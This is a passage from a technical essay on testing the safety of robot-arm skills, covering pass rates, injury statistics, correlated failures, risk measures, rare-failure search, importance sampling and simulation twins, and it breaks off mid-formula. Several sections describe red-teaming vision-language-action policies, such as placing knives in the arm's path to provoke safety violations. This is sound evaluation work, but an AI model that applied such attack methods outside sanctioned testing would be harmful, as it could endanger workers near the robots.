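*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment outside robotics. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classified forest cover, and every round used the same 2,000 test examples. One procedure accepted the highest-scoring change whenever it scored higher than the current program. Over 30 runs, 75 of the changes it accepted, nearly a fifth, brought no improvement on 50,000 examples that the procedure had never used. With 10,000 test examples, 71 accepted changes still brought no improvement.

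With the smaller test set, the reused examples overstated the final program's total improvement by 0.43 percentage points, when the real improvement was about seven points. That error may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better program. It matters more for a safety claim, because 0.43 points is almost half of a 1% failure limit.

The proposed remedy, REUSE, hides the scores from the language model and reports only whether a change was accepted. It also divides the allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions. REUSE accepted no false improvements in the 30 runs at either test-set size and achieved about the same final improvement. It accepted far fewer changes, about three per run instead of 13 with the smaller test set.

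A simulator, unlike a fixed set of examples, can easily generate new seeds, so the bench developer can freeze the skill and draw a new held-out set for each final test. The developer should also report the number of final tests, because a skill that passes on the fifth attempt has had five chances to pass by luck.

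## Why a high average leaves the dangerous cases open

Suppose the bench developer freezes the skill, draws 500 fresh seeds, runs one final test and again gets a 96% pass rate. The safety officer still cannot conclude that people may stand next to the arm. Getting from "high pass rate" to "safe" takes five more premises:

1. The trials cover the conditions that matter in use, in about the right proportions.
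2. Failures occur evenly across those conditions, so no kind of lift is much worse than the average.
3. Failures are mild.
4. Failures are independent, so one does not make another more likely.
5. The robot does the job so few times that a rare failure will probably never happen.

The argument does not always need all five premises. If no failure could hurt anyone, it would not matter how often failures happened or whether they happened together. The other four premises matter once a failure can injure someone.

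### One controller, three pass rates

*ROBOGATE*, a paper from the company behind a robot-testing tool, shows how much the choice of trials can change a pass rate. In its trials, a fixed script controlled a simulated Franka Panda, an arm with a two-fingered gripper, as it picked up and placed objects.

| Trials | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Full range: friction coefficient from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 50 grams to 2 kg, and six other conditions | 33.3% |
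| 10,000 | Narrower ranges, around values where 30% to 70% of the earlier trials had succeeded | 63.9% |
| 68 | A fixed suite of industrial scenarios | 100% |

The bench's pass rate also depended on how often the developer made the part slip. The robot and its controller determine how often the skill succeeds under each set of conditions, but the tester chooses how often those conditions come up. A pass rate therefore depends on both the skill and the tester's sampling distribution.

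A confidence bound does not remove this dependence. If the 68 scenarios were random draws from a larger set, 68 passes would put the success rate on that set above 95.7%, with 95% confidence. A script could meet that bound and still fail two trials in three over the full range. According to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, any claimed bound on rare failures depends on whether the assumed operating distribution is appropriate.

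The full range of conditions is no closer to a real factory than the 68 scenarios are. *ROBOGATE* spreads its trials over the whole range of each condition and varies the conditions independently, although larger objects tend to be heavier. These trials are useful for finding where the arm fails, but the arm could do much better than 33.3% in a factory that handles only light, rubbery parts, and worse in one that handles heavy, oily parts.

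### Where the failures gather

Failures in those trials were far from even. The arm succeeded less than 10% of the time at the lowest friction and more than 70% of the time above a coefficient of 0.8. From the two sets of 10,000 trials, *ROBOGATE* estimates the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

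The formula requires friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, but that is the formula's value for an object of about 0.64 kg. Above roughly 1.4 kg, the formula requires more friction than any of the trials had. Objects over about 1.8 kg, the heaviest in the trials, had a success rate of 6.6%, which the averages don't show.

The boundary is blurred because friction and mass alone do not decide the outcome. Even a model that used all eight conditions assigned a higher risk to a random failed trial than to a random successful one only 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

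The most common kind of failure also changes with friction. At low friction, trials most often fail by running out of time, because the object keeps slipping. Above a friction coefficient of about 0.77, collisions are the most common failure, accounting for 43% of failures, which *ROBOGATE* attributes to firmer grasps that bring the arm into contact with obstacles. A failure is therefore most likely to be a collision in the conditions with the best pass rates. Collisions may not be more frequent per trial in those conditions, because fewer trials fail.

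Dangerous behaviour can also be concentrated in particular runs. *SafeManip* (2026) measures how often a policy violates a safety rule in situations where that rule applies. Across the policies and benchmarks it tested, failed runs had about 1.7 to 7 times the violation rate of successful runs. A policy that rarely fails may therefore behave much worse in its few failures than its average suggests. Successful runs also had violations, in 0.7% to 4.1% of the situations where a rule applied.

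### A gate that allows no collisions

A developer can set a separate requirement for each kind of failure instead of relying on one average. *ROBOGATE* has a gate with five:

- The arm must succeed in at least 92% of trials.
- It must have no collisions.
- It must drop the object in at most 3% of trials.
- Its average time must be no more than 1.1 times that of a reference controller.
- Its rate of missed grasps must be no more than 1.2 times the reference rate.

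The arm must meet all five, which improves on a pass rate because extra successes cannot make up for a collision. But a finite run with no collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. After 68 trials without a collision, the upper bound on the rate is 4.3%, or up to 43 collisions a day at 1,000 lifts a day.

The zero-collision rule is also easier to pass with a shorter test, so it means little unless it specifies the number of trials. A skill that collides once in 1,000 trials on average would get through 68 trials without a collision 93% of the time, but 3,000 trials only 5% of the time.

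A count of collisions does not show how hard they were either. *ROBOGATE* also gives each policy a score out of 100, which deducts 25 points for the first collision and nothing more from that part of the score for further ones. One tested policy had 66 collisions in 68 scenarios and lost the same 25 points as it would have for a single light brush against a box.

### How bad a failure can be

Most injuries from robots are minor, but the few serious ones account for most of the cost. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost.

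That is about $48,000 per serious claim and $800 per minor one. The average over all claims is about $7,700, which is far from the average for either group. About three-quarters of the claims involved collaborative robotic arms that share a workspace with people, so the bench is the kind of workplace where such injuries occur.

The records cannot show how often a failure injures someone, because nobody files a claim for a failure that does no harm. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) uses an even more selective set of records, covering 77 accidents from severe-injury reports made to OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. In these accidents, stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The assumption that failures are mild holds only if such injuries are ruled out, even though they are not typical outcomes of a robot failure.

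### When failures share a cause

The seeded trials are close to independent because the simulator resets the scene after each one. On a real bench, conditions carry over from one attempt to the next. A slipping part can leave oil on the robot's fingers and make the next slip more likely, and a worn finger pad stays worn until someone replaces it.

Failures in a row are evidence that the results are correlated, so *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) counts them separately from isolated failures. The bench developer could look for such runs in the records of real lifts. There is no point looking in the simulated trials, because the resets prevent such runs.

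Robots that run the same software can also share a defect. Waymo's driverless taxis are a well-documented example, although they are very different from a workbench robot. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes taxis that stopped for a school bus but, in certain circumstances, drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The violations continued after the software update, and the regulator opened another investigation.

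A different defect led to a recall of almost 4,000 Waymo taxis in June 2026. Their software did not recognise construction zones and ramp closures, and some drove into closed areas. The regulator said every recalled vehicle had the fault, as ABC13 Houston reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

Suppose 20 benches run the same skill, and each has a 1% chance of behaving dangerously on a given day. On average, 0.2 benches a day will behave dangerously, whether the causes are separate or shared. If the causes are separate, even ten benches will almost never do so on the same day. If one cause affects them all, such as a new batch of oily parts, all 20 will do so together about one day in 100.

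A clean record is also weaker evidence when robots can fail from a shared cause. If low winter sunlight interferes with the cameras, a million successful lifts across 20 benches in June would not reveal it. Shared software does let a single update repair every robot, but the school-bus violations show that an update can reach the whole fleet without fixing the problem.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make this a rule for any sensible measure of risk. If two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum must equal the sum of their separate risks, so having two robots instead of one does not reduce the total.

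Backup systems can also share causes of failure. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites the 2003 blackout in North America, where backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. Using different designs helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent. Experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others repeatedly found that supposedly diverse components tend to fail together. On the bench, a second program that watches for people would add little protection against glare if it used the same camera as the policy.

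### A fallen part brings people closer

A failure can also bring people closer to the robot. In 1984, a robot in a US die-casting plant pinned an operator with 15 years' experience against a steel pole, and he died five days later. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, does not establish why he entered the robot's space while it was running. He had an air gun with him, and several co-workers thought he might have been clearing scrap metal from the floor.

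In another fatal case, a 20-year-old worker in Alabama entered a robot's station to clear a sensor fault after the assembly line stopped. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016).

These deaths fit a pattern of accidents during maintenance and other non-routine work. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, and the records of 24 mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of those 24 records described the work, which in 12 cases was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in Korea. About 46% happened while the robot was operating and the worker was doing an abnormal job, such as removing a foreign object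 without properly stopping the machine. Another 43% happened during maintenance.

Most of the US deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which usually work behind fences, so people have little reason to go near one unless something is wrong. On an open bench, where people are nearby all day, the proportions may be different. But the route from fault to injury is the same, and it makes the presence of a person depend on the failure:

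$$P(\text{drop and hand in reach}) = P(\text{drop})\,P(\text{hand in reach}\mid\text{drop}).$$

The *ROBOGATE* limit of 3% would allow 30 dropped parts a day on the bench. Suppose a worker's hand is within the arm's reach 1% of the time. If drops did not change how often this happened, a hand would be within reach after about one drop every three days, or 0.3 a day. If workers instead reach for one fallen part in five, a hand will be within reach after six drops a day, 20 times as many.

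In a simulation without people, each of those drops is an ordinary failure, and probably a safe one, so the test would not measure the danger to people even if its drop rate were exactly right.

### A thousand lifts a day

A small chance of harm on each run becomes a large chance of harm over enough runs. When NHTSA first investigated the school-bus problem, after one reported incident, Waymo's taxis were driving about two million miles a week. Partly for that reason, NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents to be "high".

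The bench arm would do 250,000 lifts in 250 working days. Even if each lift independently had a one-in-a-million chance of dangerous motion, the chance of at least one dangerous motion in that time would be 22%. Across 20 such benches, it would be 99%.

The bench trials come nowhere near supporting a figure of one in a million. Dangerous arm motion occurred in 3 of the 100 slip trials and in none of the other 400. If 2% of real lifts slip, and the simulated rates carry over to the real arm, the estimated rate per lift is

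$$0.02 \times 0.03 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.0006,$$

or 0.06%. That is 0.6 dangerous motions a day, with a 95% chance of at least one in a five-day week.

An upper bound has to allow for error in both groups of trials. The developer can divide the permitted 5% equally and calculate an exact bound for each group with a 2.5% chance of error. The slip bound is 8.5%. For ordinary lifts it is 0.92%, slightly higher than the 0.75% that a single 95% bound would give. Together they give

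$$0.02 \times 0.085 + 0.98 \times 0.0092 \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1% per lift.

| Kind of lift | Lifts a day | Dangerous trials | Estimated dangerous motions a day | Upper bound a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a slip | 20 | 3 of 100 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Without a slip | 980 | 0 of 400 | 0 | 9.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 3 of 500 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

Of the 10.7 dangerous motions a day in the bound, 9.0 come from ordinary lifts, for which the safety check found nothing wrong in four hundred trials. That many clean trials cannot exclude a rate of almost 1%, and nearly all real lifts are ordinary. The test therefore leaves the most room for an undiscovered problem in ordinary lifts. This does not mean they are the likelier source of danger, since every known case involved a slip.

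The distinction matters when the developer decides what to test next. Another 900 slip trials with the same 3% rate of dangerous motion would lower the joint bound only to about 10 a day, while another 900 ordinary trials with no dangerous motion would lower it to about 4.5.

The bound of eleven a day is cautious, because both rates would have to be at their limits at once to reach it. But it also depends on the 2% slip rate being exact. If 10% of lifts slipped, the estimate would rise to 3 dangerous motions a day and the bound to about 17.

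### What "worst case" can mean

A robot can perform well on average and still have unacceptable worst outcomes, so people who work on robot safety often ask about the worst case. Daniele Pucci, whose company makes humanoid robots, contrasts a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is "safe in the worst case" in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

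The worst case needs a stated set of conditions $S$. If $C(s)$ is the harm under condition $s$, the worst case is

$$W(S) = \max_{s \in S} C(s).$$

If $S$ contains every conceivable state, the answer is useless because it would rate good and bad designs alike as unsafe. $S$ would include a state in which someone leans over the bench with their head in the arm's path while the brakes, the sensors and the emergency stop all fail. Almost any arm strong enough to lift a 1 kg part could then cause a serious injury. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage".

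For the bench, $S$ might include parts up to 1.2 kg, friction coefficients down to 0.1, a worker's hand anywhere over the bench, and the failure of any one component. It should also include the robot's own protective actions. A humanoid needs active control to stay upright, so it can fall when switched off. A gripper that opens when it loses power would drop the part during an emergency stop.

The worst result in a set of random trials is usually not the worst result in $S$. If a dangerous combination comes up once in 1,000 trials, 500 trials will miss it 61% of the time. More random trials make a miss less likely but cannot rule one out, so a claim about the worst case needs an argument that covers all of $S$, such as a calculation of how hard the arm can hit at its maximum speed.

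### Average, tail and limit

Majumdar and Pavone explain measures of risk with an imaginary agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover the costs the robot might cause. An agency that cared only about the average would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the largest possible cost. Between these is the tail average, also called conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

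$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_t(Z)\,dt.$$

Here $Z$ is the cost, and $\text{VaR}_t(Z)$, the value at risk, is the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $t$.

The choice between these measures can reverse a decision. Suppose version A of the bench skill knocks workers' hands 1,000 times in a million lifts, and each knock costs a tenth of a working day. Version B touches a worker only once in a million lifts, but it crushes the worker's hand and causes 60 missed days of work.

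| Measure | Version A | Version B | Less risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm over a million lifts | 100 days | 60 days | B |
| Average over the worst 1,000 lifts | 0.1 day | 0.06 day | B |
| Average over the worst 100 lifts | 0.1 day | 0.6 day | A |
| Value at risk for the worst 100 lifts | 0.1 day | 0 | B |
| Worst outcome | 0.1 day | 60 days | A |

Whether A or B has the better tail average depends on how much of the tail is included, so someone has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing the results. Value at risk is zero despite the crushed hand, and would still be zero if the accident had killed the worker. A rule that harm above some level must occur in no more than a stated share of lifts has the same weakness, because it limits how often harm exceeds that level but not by how much.

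Penalising variation does not solve the problem either. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but adding the variance to the average loss gives it a score of 3.75 and the second a score of 3.44, so the second ranks better because its score is lower.

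The case for expected harm is that it counts both how often people get hurt and how badly. Preventing 1,000 bruises a year would lower expected harm, even if the worst possible injury stayed the same. Under a rule based only on the worst outcome, one crushed hand a year is as bad as one a century. Expected harm also lets an employer compare the robot with the manual job it replaces, which can injure people too.

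One reply is that the calculation needs probabilities nobody has measured well. Expected harm on the bench depends on the rate of dangerous motion, the chance that someone is in the way, and the severity of the injury. If a person were in the path of one dangerous motion in 100, the estimate of 0.6 dangerous motions a day would mean a contact about every 170 days, and the upper bound would mean one about every nine days. The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and it would be too low if people reached in after a drop.

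The other reply is that a lower average does not compensate the person whose hand the arm crushes. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car does not crash on average. Giving serious injuries more weight in the average can address this, but the result then depends on the weight. Majumdar and Pavone also warn that adjusting costs until the robot behaves well can lead to irrational decisions.

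A limit on the worst outcome avoids much of this, because the developer can require that the arm never move fast enough to break a bone in a worker's hand without knowing how often it makes a dangerous motion. The objection that such limits make every machine useless applies to a worst case over all conceivable states, and is much weaker once $S$ is explicit. The limit still does not cover harm outside $S$, and it allows frequent minor injuries. Version A would meet a limit of one lost day no matter how many hands it knocked.

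For the bench, the developer should set a speed cap first. The trials narrow the rate of dangerous motion only to between 0.6 and about 11 a day, but an engineer can measure the arm's speed and the force of an impact directly. If the cap works reliably, it protects a worker's hand at either rate. Expected harm can then help the developer choose among designs that respect the cap, such as a gripper that drops fewer parts or a tray that catches them before anyone reaches in.

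## How rare failures are searched for and their probability bounded

Even with a speed cap in place, the developer needs to know what makes the arm move dangerously and how often that happens. To find a failure, the developer can choose trials by any method, and one dangerous motion shows that something needs fixing. To estimate how often failures occur, the developer must know how likely each trial's conditions are in real use. If a search finds 40 dangerous motions in 500 trials, that does not mean the skill has an 8% rate of dangerous motion, because the search favoured trials likely to produce them.

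### Ways to search for a failure

Boundary-focused sampling concentrates trials where the skill is about as likely to fail as to pass. Suppose the bench skill nearly always passes at a friction coefficient of 0.5 and nearly always fails at 0.1. More trials at either value would add little information, so the next ones should fall in between. *ROBOGATE* chose its second 10,000 trials this way.

When many conditions vary at once, the developer can use a surrogate model, which is a cheap approximation that predicts the result of trials nobody has run. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, fit one to the first results and then run the condition $x$ with the lowest score

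$$S(x) = |m(x) - 0.5| - \kappa\,\sigma(x).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure, $\sigma(x)$ is the model's uncertainty, and $\kappa$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. They add the result to the data, refit the model and repeat. They also choose some trials at random, because a search that only refines one boundary could miss failures elsewhere.

Another method is to search for a rule violation by minimising a safety margin, such as the arm's distance from a forbidden zone. Pass/fail results can't guide this search while every trial passes, because they don't show which trials came closest to failing. If the arm stays 20 cm from the zone in one scene and 12 cm in another, the search can continue from the second. It changes the scene slightly, keeps the change if the margin shrinks, and stops when the margin turns negative, which means the arm has entered the zone.

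In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to hazardous objects. They put an object such as a knife where the arm is likely to meet it, run the policy, and find the point where the gripper came closest to it. They then move the object about a centimetre towards that point and run the policy again, for up to ten rounds.

Some failures need several unlucky events in a row. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for these with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Its actions here are random seeds. At each step the program gives the simulator a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the next disturbance, such as a pilot's turn. The reward is

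$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the run was from failing, and $p(x\mid s)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x$ in situation $s$. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure has the best total. Without the logarithm term, the search could return failures that hardly matter, such as a collision with an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment.

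The program returns to a promising sequence by replaying its seeds, then tries new continuations. This works only if the seeds determine everything random in the run. For example, LingBot-VA's sampling on RoboTwin was unseeded, so its runs could not have been replayed reliably.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions between two aircraft from 100 starting positions, and found one from 18 of those positions. In a comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. The starting positions were already likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a collision rate.

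The search also found encounters in which three aircraft received conflicting messages and the system told all of them to follow the same climb rate. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it. Engineers can learn what to fix from an example like this even when nobody knows how often the failure would happen.

Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and the older system did not. After changing the slip response, the bench developer could similarly search for lifts that the old version handles safely and the new one does not.

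### When a search finds nothing

The search found no near collision from the other 82 starting positions. Lee and colleagues point out that either none was reachable or the search missed it. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes one way to miss a failure. If the reward favours likely disturbances, the program may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. A measure of how close each run came to failing can help, but the developer has to find a suitable one.

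A search that finds no failures does not bound the failure rate. The rule of three does not apply, because the search did not draw its trials at random from the operating distribution. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model contains no violation, but it scales poorly to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model first.

The bench developer can test the search by planting a known defect, such as a speed limit that fails in one corner of the bench. If the search misses this defect, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

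### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate from trials that favour danger, the developer has to correct for how often each condition came up. Let $p(x)$ be the operating distribution and $f(x)$ the chance of failure under condition $x$. If the developer draws conditions from another distribution, $q(x)$, the overall failure rate can be written as

$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_x p(x)f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

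The last expression is an average over draws from $q$, with each failure multiplied by $p/q$. The estimate from $n$ trials is therefore

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure in a condition drawn ten times too often counts as a tenth of a failure. The method, called importance sampling, needs $q$ to give some chance to every condition in which a real failure could occur.

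Suppose one in 1,000 lifts involves a very oily part at the edge of the tray, and the skill fails on one in ten of those lifts and never on any others. The total failure rate is one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 trials would produce one failure on average, with a 37% chance of producing none.

The developer instead draws half of 1,000 trials from this region and the other half from the operating distribution. About 50 trials fail, each with a weight of about $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is

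$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0001.$$

This recovers the true rate with a typical random error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need roughly half a million trials to be as precise.

However, the test now samples the rest of the operating distribution at half the usual rate, so a failure there has a weight of 2. A single such failure adds 0.2 percentage points and raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%.

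Even if none of the about 500 trials outside the region fails, the upper bound on the failure rate there is still 0.6%, 60 times the estimate. If the developer had drawn all 1,000 trials from the operating distribution, there would have been a 90% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the bound would have been 0.3%. Targeting the oily parts gives a much better estimate of a known problem but a looser bound on unknown ones.

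The bench test has the same weakness. Slips make up 20% of its trials but an assumed 2% of real lifts, so each slip trial has a weight of 0.1 and each ordinary trial 1.225. The three dangerous motions in slip trials give the earlier estimate of 0.06%. One more dangerous motion, in an ordinary trial, would have made the estimate five times as high.

Ordinary lifts account for 9 dangerous motions a day in the bench's upper bound. To reduce that to 1, the developer would need about 3,600 ordinary trials with no dangerous motion, including the 400 already run, which is practical in simulation.

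### Choosing where to sample

If repeating a condition always gave the same result, the best $q$ would draw only failing conditions, in proportion to $p$. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one trial would be enough to find it. But constructing this $q$ requires already knowing the failure rate.

The cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds. In each round, the tester draws trials and adjusts $q$ towards the weighted failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies the method to language models, also mixes some of $p$ back into $q$ so that no weight becomes extreme.

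Dietrich and colleagues use the same kind of mixture. Their surrogate predicts where failures lie, and they draw a simple shape around that region. A share $\alpha$ of the trials comes from a distribution $s(x)$ inside the shape, and the rest come from the operating distribution:

$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x).$$

Since $q$ is never smaller than $(1-\alpha)p$, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With half the trials from each source, the largest possible weight is 2, as in the example. The trials drawn from $p$ protect the estimate if the surrogate's region is in the wrong place.

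### A confidence bound for weighted failures

The binomial bounds do not apply to weighted trials, because a failure no longer counts as exactly 1. Dietrich and colleagues adapt an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the spread of the results as well as their average. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure rate is no more than

$$\epsilon = \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

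$\bar Z$ is the weighted failure rate, $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results, and $N$ is the number of trials. A good surrogate gives failures small weights, which reduces the second term. The third term accounts for heavily weighted failures that the trials may have missed, and it remains even if $\hat V$ is zero.

For the 1,000 trials in the example, with a 5% chance of error, the terms are about 0.01%, 0.004% and 1.72%. The bound of roughly 1.7% is even looser than the 0.6% from the rule of three. With more trials, though, the third term shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the uncertainty in an ordinary failure count shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The weighted bound therefore pays off only when the developer wants a limit very close to the true rate. If failures occur as often as expected, the example would need about these numbers of trials:

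| Upper bound, for a true rate of 0.01% | Ordinary trials, binomial bound | Weighted trials, Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 60,000 | 177,000 |
| 0.011% | 3 million | 1.9 million |

Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake without hitting the car ahead. They calculated a set of supposedly safe starting conditions by assuming that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then tested the set with braking of only 3. The true failure rate was 0.845%, according to 100 million ordinary simulations. The weighted bound approached this figure at close to the $1/N$ rate, faster and more steadily than the binomial bound.

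The second system was a four-rotor drone that had to climb above 0.92 metres within a second and stay between that height and 1.5 metres for the rest of the five-second test. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, compared with a true failure rate of about 0.0137. The surrogate had missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the runs from its region.

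The improvement for the quadrotor is small, and failure rates near 1% are not especially rare. Fitting the surrogate also takes additional runs before the million that count towards the bound. DNV, one of whose researchers co-wrote the paper, notes that the bound depends on how well the simulator reflects the real system.

Neither case involves grasping. A surrogate works best when similar conditions give similar results, but contact can make almost identical lifts end differently, as happened in the replays of the can-and-basket task. On the bench, the surrogate would probably need more trials, because it would have to learn a blurred boundary between success and failure from random outcomes.

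### Finding failures of manipulation policies

Most recent work on robot arms looks for failures without estimating how often they would occur in use. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for failures across 25 scene settings, such as the positions of the objects, camera and light. Their program generates eight scenes at a time and runs the policy four times in each. It then shifts towards scenes where the policy fails more often or its network shows unfamiliar activity, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same failure.

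With a budget of 3,200 runs, the search found hundreds of difficult scenes for each of three policies. Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the scenes and ran each policy four more times in them:

| Policy | Success in standard scenes | Success in difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 96.8% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 47.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.4% | 38.0% |

The search gives a scene no credit if all four runs fail, because Zhao and colleagues want successful runs from which to retrain the policy. This makes sense for training, but a safety test should keep the scenes in which the policy fails every run. They also compared the original policy with retrained versions on a real arm, using 20 trials for each policy and task, but did not test whether the failures from simulation also occurred on the arm.

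*RedVLA* searches for safety violations instead of failed tasks. On LIBERO, it caused a violation in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs, depending on which of six policies it tested. Each scenario ran ten times with different seeds. In many of the runs with a violation, the policy still completed the task.

The more capable policies were often easier to lead into a violation, since a policy that reliably reaches its target may also reliably reach a knife lying on it. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and committed violations in 64.9% of the hazardous runs. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks and committed violations in 90.5% of the hazardous runs.

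Zhang and colleagues then put a knife on the target object and cups in the path of a real Franka arm. Over ten trials per task, the violation rate was above 80%. This is good evidence that the danger also exists outside simulation, but like the 95.5%, the figure does not measure how often violations occur in ordinary use.

A search can also predict failures without running the policy each time. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a program on labelled successes and failures to explore a map of related conditions. In a test on 500 pairs, each with one success and one failure, it ranked the failure as riskier about 81% of the time. Across 21 unfamiliar variations, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task and policy. In a much smaller check on a real UR5e arm, the program correctly ranked four objects, including one new to it, by how likely the arm was to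 fail with them. These predictions can help a developer choose which trials to run, but they do not replace the trials.

### Estimating a failure rate on a real arm

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* both searches for failures and estimates their probability. It trained a risk model on 99 runs of a real robot arm putting a banana on a plate, then used the model to favour difficult object positions in 50 test trials. After weighting the results to correct for this, the estimated failure rate was 11.15%, with a 95% interval of 6.22% to 16.72%.

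The weights varied so much that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only 12.44, calculated as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The interval comes from resampling the 50 trials, so it cannot reflect a heavily weighted failure that did not occur in them. It could be too narrow, because one such failure can change the estimate a lot, as the one outside the oily region did earlier. According to the paper, its results do not certify safety around people.

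The same method needed far more runs when failures were rarer. The paper used roughly 120,000 weighted runs for a simulated four-legged robot that failed about 0.036% of the time.

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 real-world evaluations on three tasks, varying three factors. Choosing each test based on earlier results typically required at least 20% to 40% fewer trials than random testing.

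All these methods can test only the conditions that someone has included. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real Franka arm, with 40 trials per condition across four tasks. The policy succeeded in 77.5% of trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. The 25 settings that Zhao and colleagues searched include the colour of reflected light, but no mirrors. If the bench has a polished steel top, the developer has to add its reflections to the simulation before a search can show whether they cause failures.

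## How far simulated results carry over to the real robot

The developer has to fit the digital twin to the workplace by measuring the bench, modelling the parts and matching the twin to recordings of the real arm. Modelling the reflections from a steel bench top would be another step. Every figure from the 500 bench trials depends on how well the twin is fitted.

### Fitting a twin to a workplace

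A twin usually holds two versions of each object: a detailed surface for the simulated camera, and a simpler collision shape that the physics engine uses to work out what touches what. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent-World*, built twins of laboratory workstations and warn that a tube rack can look right while its collision shape blocks the holes.

Their system turns each skill's requirements into measurements. A tube fits in the rack only if the clearance

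$$g = r_{\text{hole}} - r_{\text{tube}} - e$$

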